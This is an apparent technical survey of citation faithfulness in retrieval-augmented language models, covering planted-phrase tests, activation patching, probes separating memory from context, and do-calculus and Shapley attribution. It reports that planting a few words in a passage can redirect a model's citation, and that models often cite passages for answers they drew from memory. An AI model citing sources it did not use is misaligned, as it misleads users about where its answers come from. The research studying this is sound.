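Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding a phrase to a document would make Command R+ cite that document for the phrase. They took a short phrase that the model had written with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and ran the model again. The model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the runs in which the model wrote the phrase again, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

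Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B and counted all runs. When they planted four words from a claim in a retrieved but uncited passage, the model cited that passage for the claim 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the time on three benchmarks that use Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one that uses web pages. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

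They also added a control run without the planted words. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. Counting any citation of these passages gives a rate of 100% without planting, because the experimenters chose them for having citations, and 79% to 90% with planting. The high rate with planting therefore doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. Counting only citations for the claim in question gives 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the specific phrase, so counting unrelated citations may not explain their 55%. The two studies used different models, phrases and scoring rules, and nobody has worked out which difference matters.

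These tests show that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. The model could have read Ledger's name in the right article both times and gone wrong only when choosing what to cite. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to rely on the passages might reasonably cite the cartoon passage, since it contained the claim's words after the edit.

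Training a model to answer correctly does not seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them 3 percentage points more often on web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more.

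### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to find out what triggers a citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They copied activations between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Their outcome measure was the logit of an opening bracket minus that of a full stop, which shows whether the model starts a citation, not which city it names.

On the Kampala prompt, the process they describe begins in the first layer, where an MLP adds information to "Uganda" in the document. That information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activation at this second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Many heads in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Disrupting one of them, head 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head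 typically recovered only 10% to 30%. An AND gate with many inputs would behave this way. Near the end, components including head 13 in layer 24 favour the bracket over the full stop.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model follows a shallow rule of citing a document if it mentions the same entity as the question. This is plausible, but their irrelevant documents were facts about other subjects, so they lacked both the entity and the answer. The comparison therefore does not establish whether the model responds to the entity or to the answer. A document stating that Uganda exports coffee would distinguish them, because it mentions the entity but does not answer the question.

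They also expected that in a faithful model the decision to cite would depend heavily on the internal representation of the answer, but this was not among the strongest influences. They take this to suggest that the model may choose its citations separately from its answers. However, patching detects only what differs between the two runs. If the model named Kampala in both, the representation of the answer may have differed too little to have much effect, wherever the answer came from. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not check whether answering and citing share components.

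The value-replacement experiment supports their conclusion more directly. Llama-3.1-8B cited a passage for 66 of the 70 answers in which it had ignored the passages' date. These models can evidently cite a passage even when the answer did not come from the passages.

Van Dort and Heuss then confirmed that the components they had found affect citation by changing the components' strength. Multiplying the outputs of the citation-promoting components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the components required for citation by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

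On 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, where a correct citation must name all the required documents and no others, the method raised the share of correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. At a slightly higher setting, the number of questions with both a correct answer and a correct citation rose from 4 to 124, but the model still failed on about 98% of the questions. Strengthening these components makes the model cite more often, but nothing in the method ensures that the extra citations name the documents the model used.

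### Ten methods on the same claims

Replacing a value and generating a new answer is too slow to do for every claim in a deployed system. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether ten faster methods could identify answers that the model gave from memory. They scored each method by its AUROC (called AUC earlier), where 0.5 is chance.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
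|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing all passages, at the disputed value (two methods) | 0.79 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Effect of removing all passages, over more of the answer (two methods) | 0.67 and 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Sufficiency of passages | 0.67 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Leave-one-out (two versions) | 0.61 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Necessity of passages | 0.59 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
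| Likelihood margin between memory and passages | 0.46 | 0.38–0.53 |

The best methods compare the model's probabilities for the disputed date with and without the passages. If the model already gives 1977 a high probability without them, the passages change that probability little, and the answer is more likely to have come from memory. Measuring the same change over a whole sentence works less well because most of its words have nothing to do with the date.

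These scores apply only when the number to check is already known. When the method had to pick the most suspicious number in each Qwen2.5-7B answer, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Abbas and colleagues argue that checking entailment can't show whether a model used the passage it cites, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. In their test, however, the classifier read edited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the number in the answer for none of the 35 answers from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited answers that came from the passages. Searching for the number would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The classifier scored near chance because it missed a plain mismatch between dates, and three other classifiers did little better. The argument is sound for unedited passages, because both kinds of answer agree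 with their sources, but that follows from the definitions and not from this experiment.

The comparison also includes no method that reads attention weights or hidden states, and no model with more than 14 billion parameters. For every method except ContextCite, the experimenters wrote their own code to compute the quantity that the method computes instead of running the published software.

### Why deletion and editing disagree

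ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random deletions for each claim. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims, but the 95% interval for ContextCite runs from 0.41 to 0.61, so there is no good evidence that it did worse. Both methods score poorly here partly because the test measures something different from what they were designed to measure.

The difference shows up in a separate check, in which Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages. Combining the results gives these counts:

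| | Repeated the original value after the edit | Gave the false value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the original value without passages | 29 | 191 |
| Did not give it without passages | 6 | 199 |

For the 191 claims in the top right cell (45% of the total), the value stays the same when the passages are deleted but changes when they are edited. This suggests that the model was following the passages even though it did not need them. Both effects are correct, but deletion compares the original passages with no passages, while editing compares them with altered ones. A deletion method that gives these passages low scores therefore correctly measures what they added, but is marked wrong under the value-replacement labels.

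Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation does not settle these cases, because it requires a causal impact but does not specify what would have replaced the document.

A more literal test of citations would remove each retrieved document in turn and check whether removing the cited ones changes the answer most. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) presents a system for this, but the main run of 7,405 questions skipped the removals to save time. The paper reports one worked example, in which a cited document had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. This example is weak evidence because the system normally sets its threshold at the median influence score, so about half of the documents count as influential however small their effects.

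### Reading the source from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) trained probes to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt. Running such a probe would take almost no extra compute, since it uses activations that the model computes anyway.

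They avoided conflicts between the model's memory and the passage by making only one available at a time. They took names from Wikipedia passages and used three kinds of prompt to check whether the model could recall each one. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to remember it; otherwise, they left it in so that the model had to read it. This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

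The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.95 to 0.96 on new examples. A linear probe trained on this data also reached an accuracy of 0.92 to nearly 1 on two question-answering benchmarks. However, every question in one benchmark came with a passage containing the answer, and no question in the other came with a passage, so a probe that merely detected whether a relevant passage was present would do well on both.

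Several controls test for such shortcuts:

- Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so wording alone explains some of the success but not most of it.
- When the experimenters paired known facts with irrelevant passages, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory. It was therefore not just detecting that the prompt contained a passage.
- When the passage contained the answer's words in an unrelated context, accuracy fell to 0.724 for the linear probe and 0.541 for a more complex one. The complex probe had apparently learned to look for repeated words.
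- When both memory and the passage could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage.

Brink and colleagues take the last result to mean that models tend to answer from the passage rather than stored knowledge when they have both. This reasoning is circular, because the only evidence for where those answers came from is the probe itself. The result does show that the probe is not simply detecting stored knowledge. But a probe that detected whether a relevant passage contained the answer would give a similar result, whichever source the model had used.

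The better evidence comes from prompts in which the two sources conflict. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that make a false statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and then ask the model to complete the same fact. They labelled each response by whether it repeated the false statement or the model's earlier answer. Every prompt contains the false answer, so a probe can't infer the label from its presence. The probe Brink and colleagues trained without conflicts scored 0.77 to 0.81 on these prompts, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the probe Tighidet and colleagues designed for them. It did much worse on some topics, scoring only 0.37 for Mistral-7B on facts about companies and products.

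A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the source, but the model might not use that information. Brink and colleagues could have tested this by shifting the activations in the direction that the probe reads and checking whether the model switched from the remembered answer to the one in the passage, but they did not.

For attribution, though, a reliable trace might be enough, even if it had no effect on the answer. The attention-based method AT2 is useful in this way after training on random deletions. But the probe's training labels cover only cases where just one of the two sources was available. In ordinary retrieval the model often has both, and nobody has labels to check the probe against in those cases.

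### What the model knew and what it used

Abbas and colleagues met the same obstacle with their own detector, which got its information from what the model could do before seeing the passages. With the passages in the prompt, the probability of the disputed number and the spread of the alternatives predicted nothing useful for five of the six models. They examined only output probabilities, which is too little to support their inference that a detector that reads the model's state while it writes an answer measures the wrong quantity. A hidden-state probe might find a signal that those probabilities do not show, but nobody has yet tested one on their labels.

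Whether the model already knows a value helps predict whether it will answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 13.2% of the cases where it already knew the value and 2.9% of those where it did not. But it followed the edited passages in most cases where it knew the value, so flagging every known fact as answered from memory would usually be wrong. The detector's AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.776 over all claims but only 0.651 over those the model already knew, which include 29 of the 35 answers from memory.

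The detector is therefore hard to use. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory, so most flags would cast doubt on sound citations. For someone who considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm, flagging would be justified if only 25% of flagged claims came from memory. Even with that weighting, flagging brought no benefit for three of the six models.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector measures what the model knew rather than what it used, and they regard separating the two as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that the labels come from replacing a value in the passage, which shows whether the model follows the passage or its memory when they disagree. The original passage and the model's memory usually agree, however, and both may then have raised the probability of the same answer. Working out how much each contributed would require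 tracing the answer inside the model, as van Dort and Heuss did for the citation.

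## What do the rules of do-calculus add when the model can be rerun?

Most of the tests described so far change a document or an activation and run the model again. Pearl developed do-calculus for cases where nobody can run the experiment. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) begins with farmers who fumigate their soil to increase oat yields. The farmers insist on choosing the plots themselves, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. Pearl asks whether one can still calculate the effect of fumigation from the records and a graph of what affects what. The effect is identifiable if every model that fits both the graph and the records implies the same effect.

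### The three rules

All three rules rely on a test called d-separation. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Information can pass along a chain (A → B → C) or from a common cause (A ← B → C) unless we have observed B. It can pass through a common effect (A → B ← C) only if we have observed B or something downstream of it. A set of observed variables d-separates two other variables if it blocks every path between them.

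In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are sets of variables with no members in common, and do(x) is short for do(X = x).

Rule 1 adds or drops an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W separate Y from Z after we delete all arrows into X.

Rule 2 exchanges an intervention for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W separate Y from Z after we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.

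Rule 3 adds or drops an intervention:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W separate Y from Z after we delete all arrows into X, and then all arrows into those members of Z that have no direct or indirect effect on any member of W.

Setting X cuts it off from its usual causes, so every rule deletes the arrows into X. Rule 2 also deletes the arrows out of Z, which removes Z's own effect on Y and leaves only the "back-door" paths, those that start with an arrow into Z. If conditioning on the observed variables blocks all of these paths, any remaining association between Z and Y must be Z's effect, so observing a value of Z gives the same distribution of Y as setting Z to that value.

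Rule 1 covers cases like a search service that keeps two copies of its index. The copy that handles a request may affect which documents are retrieved, but once we set the documents ourselves, knowing which copy was used gives us no more information about the answer. The rule is convenient, but Huang and Valtorta (2012) show in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that it is redundant, because rule 2 followed by rule 3 can always replace it.

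In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the rules were sufficient to derive every identifiable effect. Two groups independently proved in 2006 that they are, and their papers went online in 2012. Huang and Valtorta started from an algorithm that finds a formula for every such effect, and showed that the rules and ordinary probability theory can reproduce each of its steps. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, extended this result to effects within a subgroup, such as the effect of a document on questions about obscure subjects. If the rules cannot remove do() from the expression for such an effect, no other method can calculate the effect from the same graph and the same full record of the observed variables.

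### Two results for a retrieval system

For a fixed collection and model, the earlier graph of a RAG system has three arrows: question to documents (Q → D), question to answer (Q → Y) and documents to answer (D → Y). The first result is

P(y | do(d), q) = P(y | d, q)

This is rule 2 with D in place of Z, Q in place of W, and no X. Deleting the arrow out of D leaves one path between the documents and the answer, D ← Q → Y. That path is closed because we have observed Q, the common cause.

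The right-hand side is the distribution that a language model computes from its prompt, and it is the same whether a retriever or an experimenter put d in the prompt. Running the model on an edited prompt therefore gives an interventional result that needs no statistical correction.

The second result drops the question from the left-hand side, which gives an average effect. In the earlier log of 2,000 questions, the relevant feature of a question was whether its subject was popular or obscure. Call this S, and put it in the place of Q in the graph. By ordinary probability theory,

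P(y | do(d)) = Σ P(y | do(d), s) · P(s | do(d)), summed over both values of S

Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y | d, s), as before. Rule 3 turns the second into P(s). After we delete the arrow into D, the only path between S and D is S → Y ← D, which stays closed because Y is a common effect that we haven't observed. Put simply, pasting in a document does not change what the question was about. The result is back-door adjustment:

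P(y | do(d)) = Σ P(y | d, s) · P(s), summed over both values of S

Half the questions in the log were about popular subjects, so accuracy is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70 with the right document and 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.575 without it. The difference is 0.125, the same as in the imagined experiment earlier, but this calculation uses only the log.

Someone who has the system doesn't need the second result, because they can measure the 0.70 directly by pasting the right document into all 2,000 prompts and counting the correct answers. Pearl said in his 2012 lecture that the distribution after an intervention is "readily computed from any fully specified model", and a language model with its weights is about as fully specified as a model can be. With full access, the do-operator specifies which run to make, and the rules add almost nothing.

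The rules of do-calculus still have one modest use when the model can be rerun, because they can show how to apply a measured effect to a different population. Suppose an engineer finds in a test that providing the right document raises accuracy by 0.05 on popular questions and 0.20 on obscure ones. Privacy restrictions prevent the engineer from rerunning the model on customers' questions, but the company knows that 80% of them are about popular subjects. If popularity is the only relevant difference between the test questions and the customers' questions, the expected effect for customers is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

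Reweighting like this can also introduce errors. In Pearl's example, someone wants to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York. If New Yorkers are older, the effect for each age group has to be weighted by that group's share of New York's population. But suppose the cities have the same age distribution and differ only in language proficiency, which is correlated with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. The original result then applies unchanged, and reweighting by language proficiency would make it wrong. The rules show whether a given graph calls for reweighting.

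### When only the logs are left

The rules matter more when the model can't be rerun, such as when a company has retired it or an outside auditor receives only the logs. Back-door adjustment may then be the only way to estimate a document's effect, and it fails if the logs omit a confounder.

Many assistants use a customer's history both to choose documents and to write the answer. If the log does not record that history, the path D ← history → Y stays open. An invented example shows the damage. In a log where half the requests had a certain document, 80% of the answers with it were correct and 40% of those without it. At least two systems could have produced these figures:

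- In one, history has no influence, and the document raises accuracy from 40% to 80%.
- In the other, the document has no effect at all. Half the customers have a long history. They get correct answers 85% of the time, and the retriever finds the document for 90% of their requests. The rest get correct answers 35% of the time, and the retriever finds the document for 10% of their requests.

In the second system, accuracy with the document is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80, and without it 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.40. The document's effect is therefore 0.40 in this system and zero in the first, but their logs are identical, so collecting more of the same records would not distinguish them. Pearl's 1995 paper calls this graph a bow pattern, in which a treatment affects an outcome and a hidden common cause directly affects both.

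Suppose the company had instead randomly assigned requests to one of two search settings, which affect the answer only through the documents. It could then identify the effect of the setting from the log, but not the effect of the document. Pearl compares this to a clinical trial in which some patients do not take the treatment they were assigned. Such data give upper and lower bounds on the treatment's effect, but an exact figure requires further assumptions.

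A variable between the document and the answer can be more useful. Suppose the program shortens long prompts by dropping some of the search results at random. Among requests where the search returned the document, we can compare the prompts that kept it with those that lost it. Customers' history cannot bias this comparison, because it does not influence what the program drops. This is close to Pearl's front-door criterion. In his example, smoking leads to cancer through tar in the lungs, and an unmeasured gene might cause both the smoking and the cancer. His formula would give the average effect over all requests, but it needs some prompts that contain the document even though the search did not return it. No such prompts exist, so the comparison covers only requests where the search returned the document. The comparison would be biased if the program dropped the longest documents instead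 of random ones and long documents tended to accompany hard questions.

Even a log that records every confounder may lack some of the combinations of values needed to estimate an effect. Shpitser and Pearl note that the effect of setting a variable to some value is not well defined if that value never occurs together with some values of the variable's causes. Suppose the retriever had never found the right document for an obscure question. The log would then contain no data on the model's accuracy on obscure questions with the right document, and that accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall accuracy if every question came with the right document would lie between 0.45 and 0.95, and the document's average effect between −0.125 and 0.375.

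The problem is worse for single questions. Many retrievers always return the same documents for the same question, so the log doesn't show how the model would have answered that exact wording with other documents. An analyst has to group similar questions together, as the popular and obscure groups do, and assume that the retriever's success within a group is unrelated to how hard the questions are. Rerunning the model avoids both problems, because the model can compute an answer for any pair of question and document, including pairs missing from the log.

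The completeness theorems also assume that one log records all the observed variables together. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, prove that the rules can fall short when the records are fragmentary. In their example, a hidden cause affects X and Z, X affects W, and Z affects T. Three tables record X with Z, X with T, and Z with W, and the aim is to find out how W and T vary together. In the simple family of models that they use for the proof, the correlations satisfy

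r(W, T) = r(X, T) · r(Z, W) / r(X, Z)

If the correlations on the right are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20, the missing one is 0.04. If X and Z are uncorrelated, the formula becomes 0/0, although the correct value is 0. The three tables always determine the answer, but the rules can produce only formulas that use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and no single formula of that kind works in every case. Kivva and colleagues also give what they believe is the first formal definition of completeness for problems of this general kind, and the 2006 theorems hold under it.

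### Credit for an input the model ignores

Attribution based on ordinary runs can also credit an input that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that has two inputs and returns the first, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A similar case would be two documents that the retriever always returns together, only one of which the model reads.

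Computing a Shapley value requires the model's output when some inputs are missing. The usual solution is to average over the missing inputs in one of two ways. A conditional expectation averages only over cases that match the known inputs, while a marginal expectation averages over all cases. The table shows the results when both inputs are 1.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, no input known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
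| Average output, only the first known | 1 | 1 |
| Average output, only the second known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the first input | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the second input | 0.25 | 0 |

Under conditional expectations, the ignored input gets half the credit. As the third row shows, observing that the second input is 1 tells us that the first is also 1, but setting the second to 1 would leave the first unchanged.

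Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal version by separating features of the world from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The features may have common causes, but an experimenter can enter any numbers at all. Setting some inputs breaks their connection with the rest, which keep their usual joint distribution, so

E[Y | do(some inputs)] = average of f over the usual distribution of the other inputs

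This is back-door adjustment again, with the other inputs as the adjustment variables. Its only causal assumption is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program.

SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, defined them with conditional expectations but used marginal expectations as an approximation because they are easier to compute. Other researchers were working on better approximations. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectations were the right quantity, so approximating the conditional ones more closely would make the results worse.

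Their numerical tests add little to the argument. They used linear models and defined an input's correct contribution as its coefficient times its difference from its average. The marginal version came closer to this in simulated data and in recordings from smartphone sensors. But for a linear model, this contribution is the marginal Shapley value, so they had already assumed that the marginal version is correct.

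The deletion methods described earlier do not have this problem. ContextCite, for example, removes sources at random, so even documents that the retriever always returns together are removed independently, and one that the model ignores should get a score near zero. The problem returns if someone estimates a document's importance by comparing logged answers produced with and without it.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) objects that marginal values ignore effects that pass from one input to another. In its example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and does not use the season. A day at 13 degrees gets the same explanation in autumn and in winter, although that is cool for autumn and warm for winter. The paper instead applies do() to the features of the world. If season affects temperature, setting the season changes the expected temperature and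 therefore the prediction, so the season gets some credit.

They compare four causal explanations for the same correlation between an input the model uses and one it doesn't. The table shows whether the unused input gets any credit.

| Causal relation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ignored input affects the used one | no | yes | yes |
| The used input affects the ignored one | no | yes | no |
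| A hidden cause affects both | no | yes | no |
| Each affects the other | no | yes | yes |

Only causal values depend on the direction of the arrows, so they require a causal graph of the inputs, which the data alone cannot supply. (In the first row, the credit for the indirect effect also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over both orders gives the season half of it, while insisting that causes come first gives it all.)

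Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, agrees with Janzing and colleagues. He shows that, for two inputs, the conditional values are the average of the values from two graphs, one in which the first input affects the second and one in which the second affects the first. He concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation. The algebra is not surprising, since a Shapley value for two inputs is always an average over two orders, but it explains where the unearned credit comes from.

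Rozenfeld also concedes that the marginal version feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a driver's licence for someone under 16, but he regards this as a practical problem rather than a conceptual one. The problem seems fairly mild for retrieved documents, because language models can read almost any mixture of passages, though answers to very odd mixtures may not reveal much about ordinary use.

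With a single search, the choice between marginal and causal values hardly matters, because the question determines all the documents and no document affects another, as in the third row of the table. The choice matters when a system reads one document and then writes a new search. Suppose the first document names a film's director, the system searches for that name, and the answer comes entirely from the second document. Deleting the first document from the final prompt changes nothing, but deleting it before the second search may prevent the system from finding the answer. The first deletion measures the direct effect and the second measures the total effect. An engineer with access to the system can run both, so the disagreement is about which effect to measure.

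### Causal graphs in recent papers on retrieval

Some papers from 2026 apply Pearl's framework to RAG, but they differ widely in how much causal reasoning supports the notation. A January paper by Ren and colleagues contains a real derivation, which applies the back-door criterion to their graph to obtain P(answer | do(prompt)) = P(answer | prompt, question). This has the same form as the first result above, but the treatment is the wording of the instructions, not a document. One prompt tells the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the retrieved context was poor, and another attributes the error to how the model used the context. Ren and colleagues ran every prompt on every question, so there was no confounding to remove.

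Their derivation also misstates the required condition as independence of prompt and answer given the question, which, taken literally, means the prompt has no effect on the answer. Rule 2 requires this independence only in the graph without the arrow from prompt to answer.

The estimation step leaves the causal language with even less meaning. A further prompt instructs the model to count how often each answer appeared among the three runs and to assign those frequencies to all three prompts. If the answers were Paris, Paris and Lyon, every prompt gets 0.67 for Paris and 0.33 for Lyon, so the estimated effect of switching from one prompt to another is zero by construction. Ren and colleagues report that the system's confidence matched its accuracy better on two datasets. Agreement among three answers may well be a useful sign of confidence, but the improvement does not support the causal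 analysis.

*From Association to Causation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to improve retrieval. In the graph, a document has two causes: the keywords it shares with the question and its remaining keywords. These are unrelated at first, but selecting a document conditions on their common effect. By d-separation, this creates an association between the question and the remaining keywords. The method therefore ranks documents by how similar their remaining keywords are to the question, so a document that merely repeats the question's words should rank lower.

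The derivation is valid for the paper's graph, but it shows only that an association exists, not whether it is positive or negative. Selection on a common effect often produces a negative association, because a document that matches the question strongly on some words can be selected even if it matches less well on the others. The graph therefore does not establish that greater similarity means a better document. The paper itself describes its score as "not an identified causal estimand".

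The results are mixed. In a company's collection of 471 documents, the method moved a relevant guideline from sixth place into the top three. On a small collection built to reproduce the problem of repeated keywords, it improved the average rank of the right document from 2.88 to 1.25, while a trained neural reranker achieved 2.63. But it did worse than ordinary similarity search on three public benchmarks.

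In Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, the interventions are real but the rules play no part. They study questions that contain a false belief, such as "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?" A false belief is a plausible confounder, because it can both attract misleading documents and push the model towards a wrong answer. They hold a document fixed, run the model on several altered versions of the question, and record

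score of document = share of altered questions that the model answers correctly

A smaller network then learns to predict this score, so the system can rank documents without all the extra runs. Holding the document fixed while changing the question prevents the false belief from affecting retrieval, as do() requires. But the score measures how well the model does with the document, without subtracting how well it does when the document is absent. If the model can name the painter of the Mona Lisa without help, despite the false belief, an irrelevant document will also score 1. Attribution would require repeating the runs without the document.

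### Would this answer have changed?

Do-calculus covers distributions under interventions. Even perfect knowledge of those distributions may not be enough to determine whether a particular answer would have been different, which is a counterfactual question.

Suppose the model answers "Kampala" with probability 0.9 when it has the document and 0.6 when it does not, and it answered "Kampala" in one run with the document. Imagine 100 runs with the document, each repeated with the same random numbers but without the document. "Kampala" appears in 90 of the original runs and 60 of the repeats. At least 30 of the 90 "Kampala" answers must therefore change when the document is removed, and at most 40 can change, because only 40 of the repeats give another answer. The probability that the answer in the observed run depended on the document is thus between 33% (30/90) and 44% (40/90), and the exact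 figure depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens.

Pearl defines a counterfactual as the outcome of the altered model with all background factors unchanged, which here means the same random numbers. Anyone who has the model, the sampling program and the stored seed can delete the document, rerun the program with the same numbers, and see whether the answer changes. Methods that score a fixed answer by its log-probability don't depend on which random numbers were drawn, because they measure how much less likely the answer would have been without the document.

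Activation patching raises the same distinction. In his 2012 lecture, Pearl contrasts two ways to separate a direct effect from an indirect one. The controlled direct effect holds the intermediate variable at one stated value while the treatment changes:

E(Y | do(X = 1, M = m)) − E(Y | do(X = 0, M = m))

A controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the treatment while holding an intermediate variable at a chosen value. In a RAG system, one would fix an attention head's output at a chosen vector and then swap the documents. This effect contains only do() expressions, so the rules of do-calculus fully determine when one can calculate it from records. Natural effects instead give the intermediate variable the value it would have had under the other treatment, which no trial on patients can arrange. Pearl lists conditions under which records are still enough to calculate natural effects,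 for example that measured variables close the back-door paths between the intermediate variable and the outcome. Do-calculus can then help calculate the parts of the formula for the natural effect.

For a neural network, none of these conditions is necessary, because its equations are available. Activation patching computes the natural indirect effect directly.

An auditor with only the logs is in a much weaker position. If the logs contain every confounder and every necessary combination, back-door adjustment can recover average probabilities like the 0.9 and 0.6 for a group of similar questions, but it can't narrow the range of 33% to 44% for any one answer.
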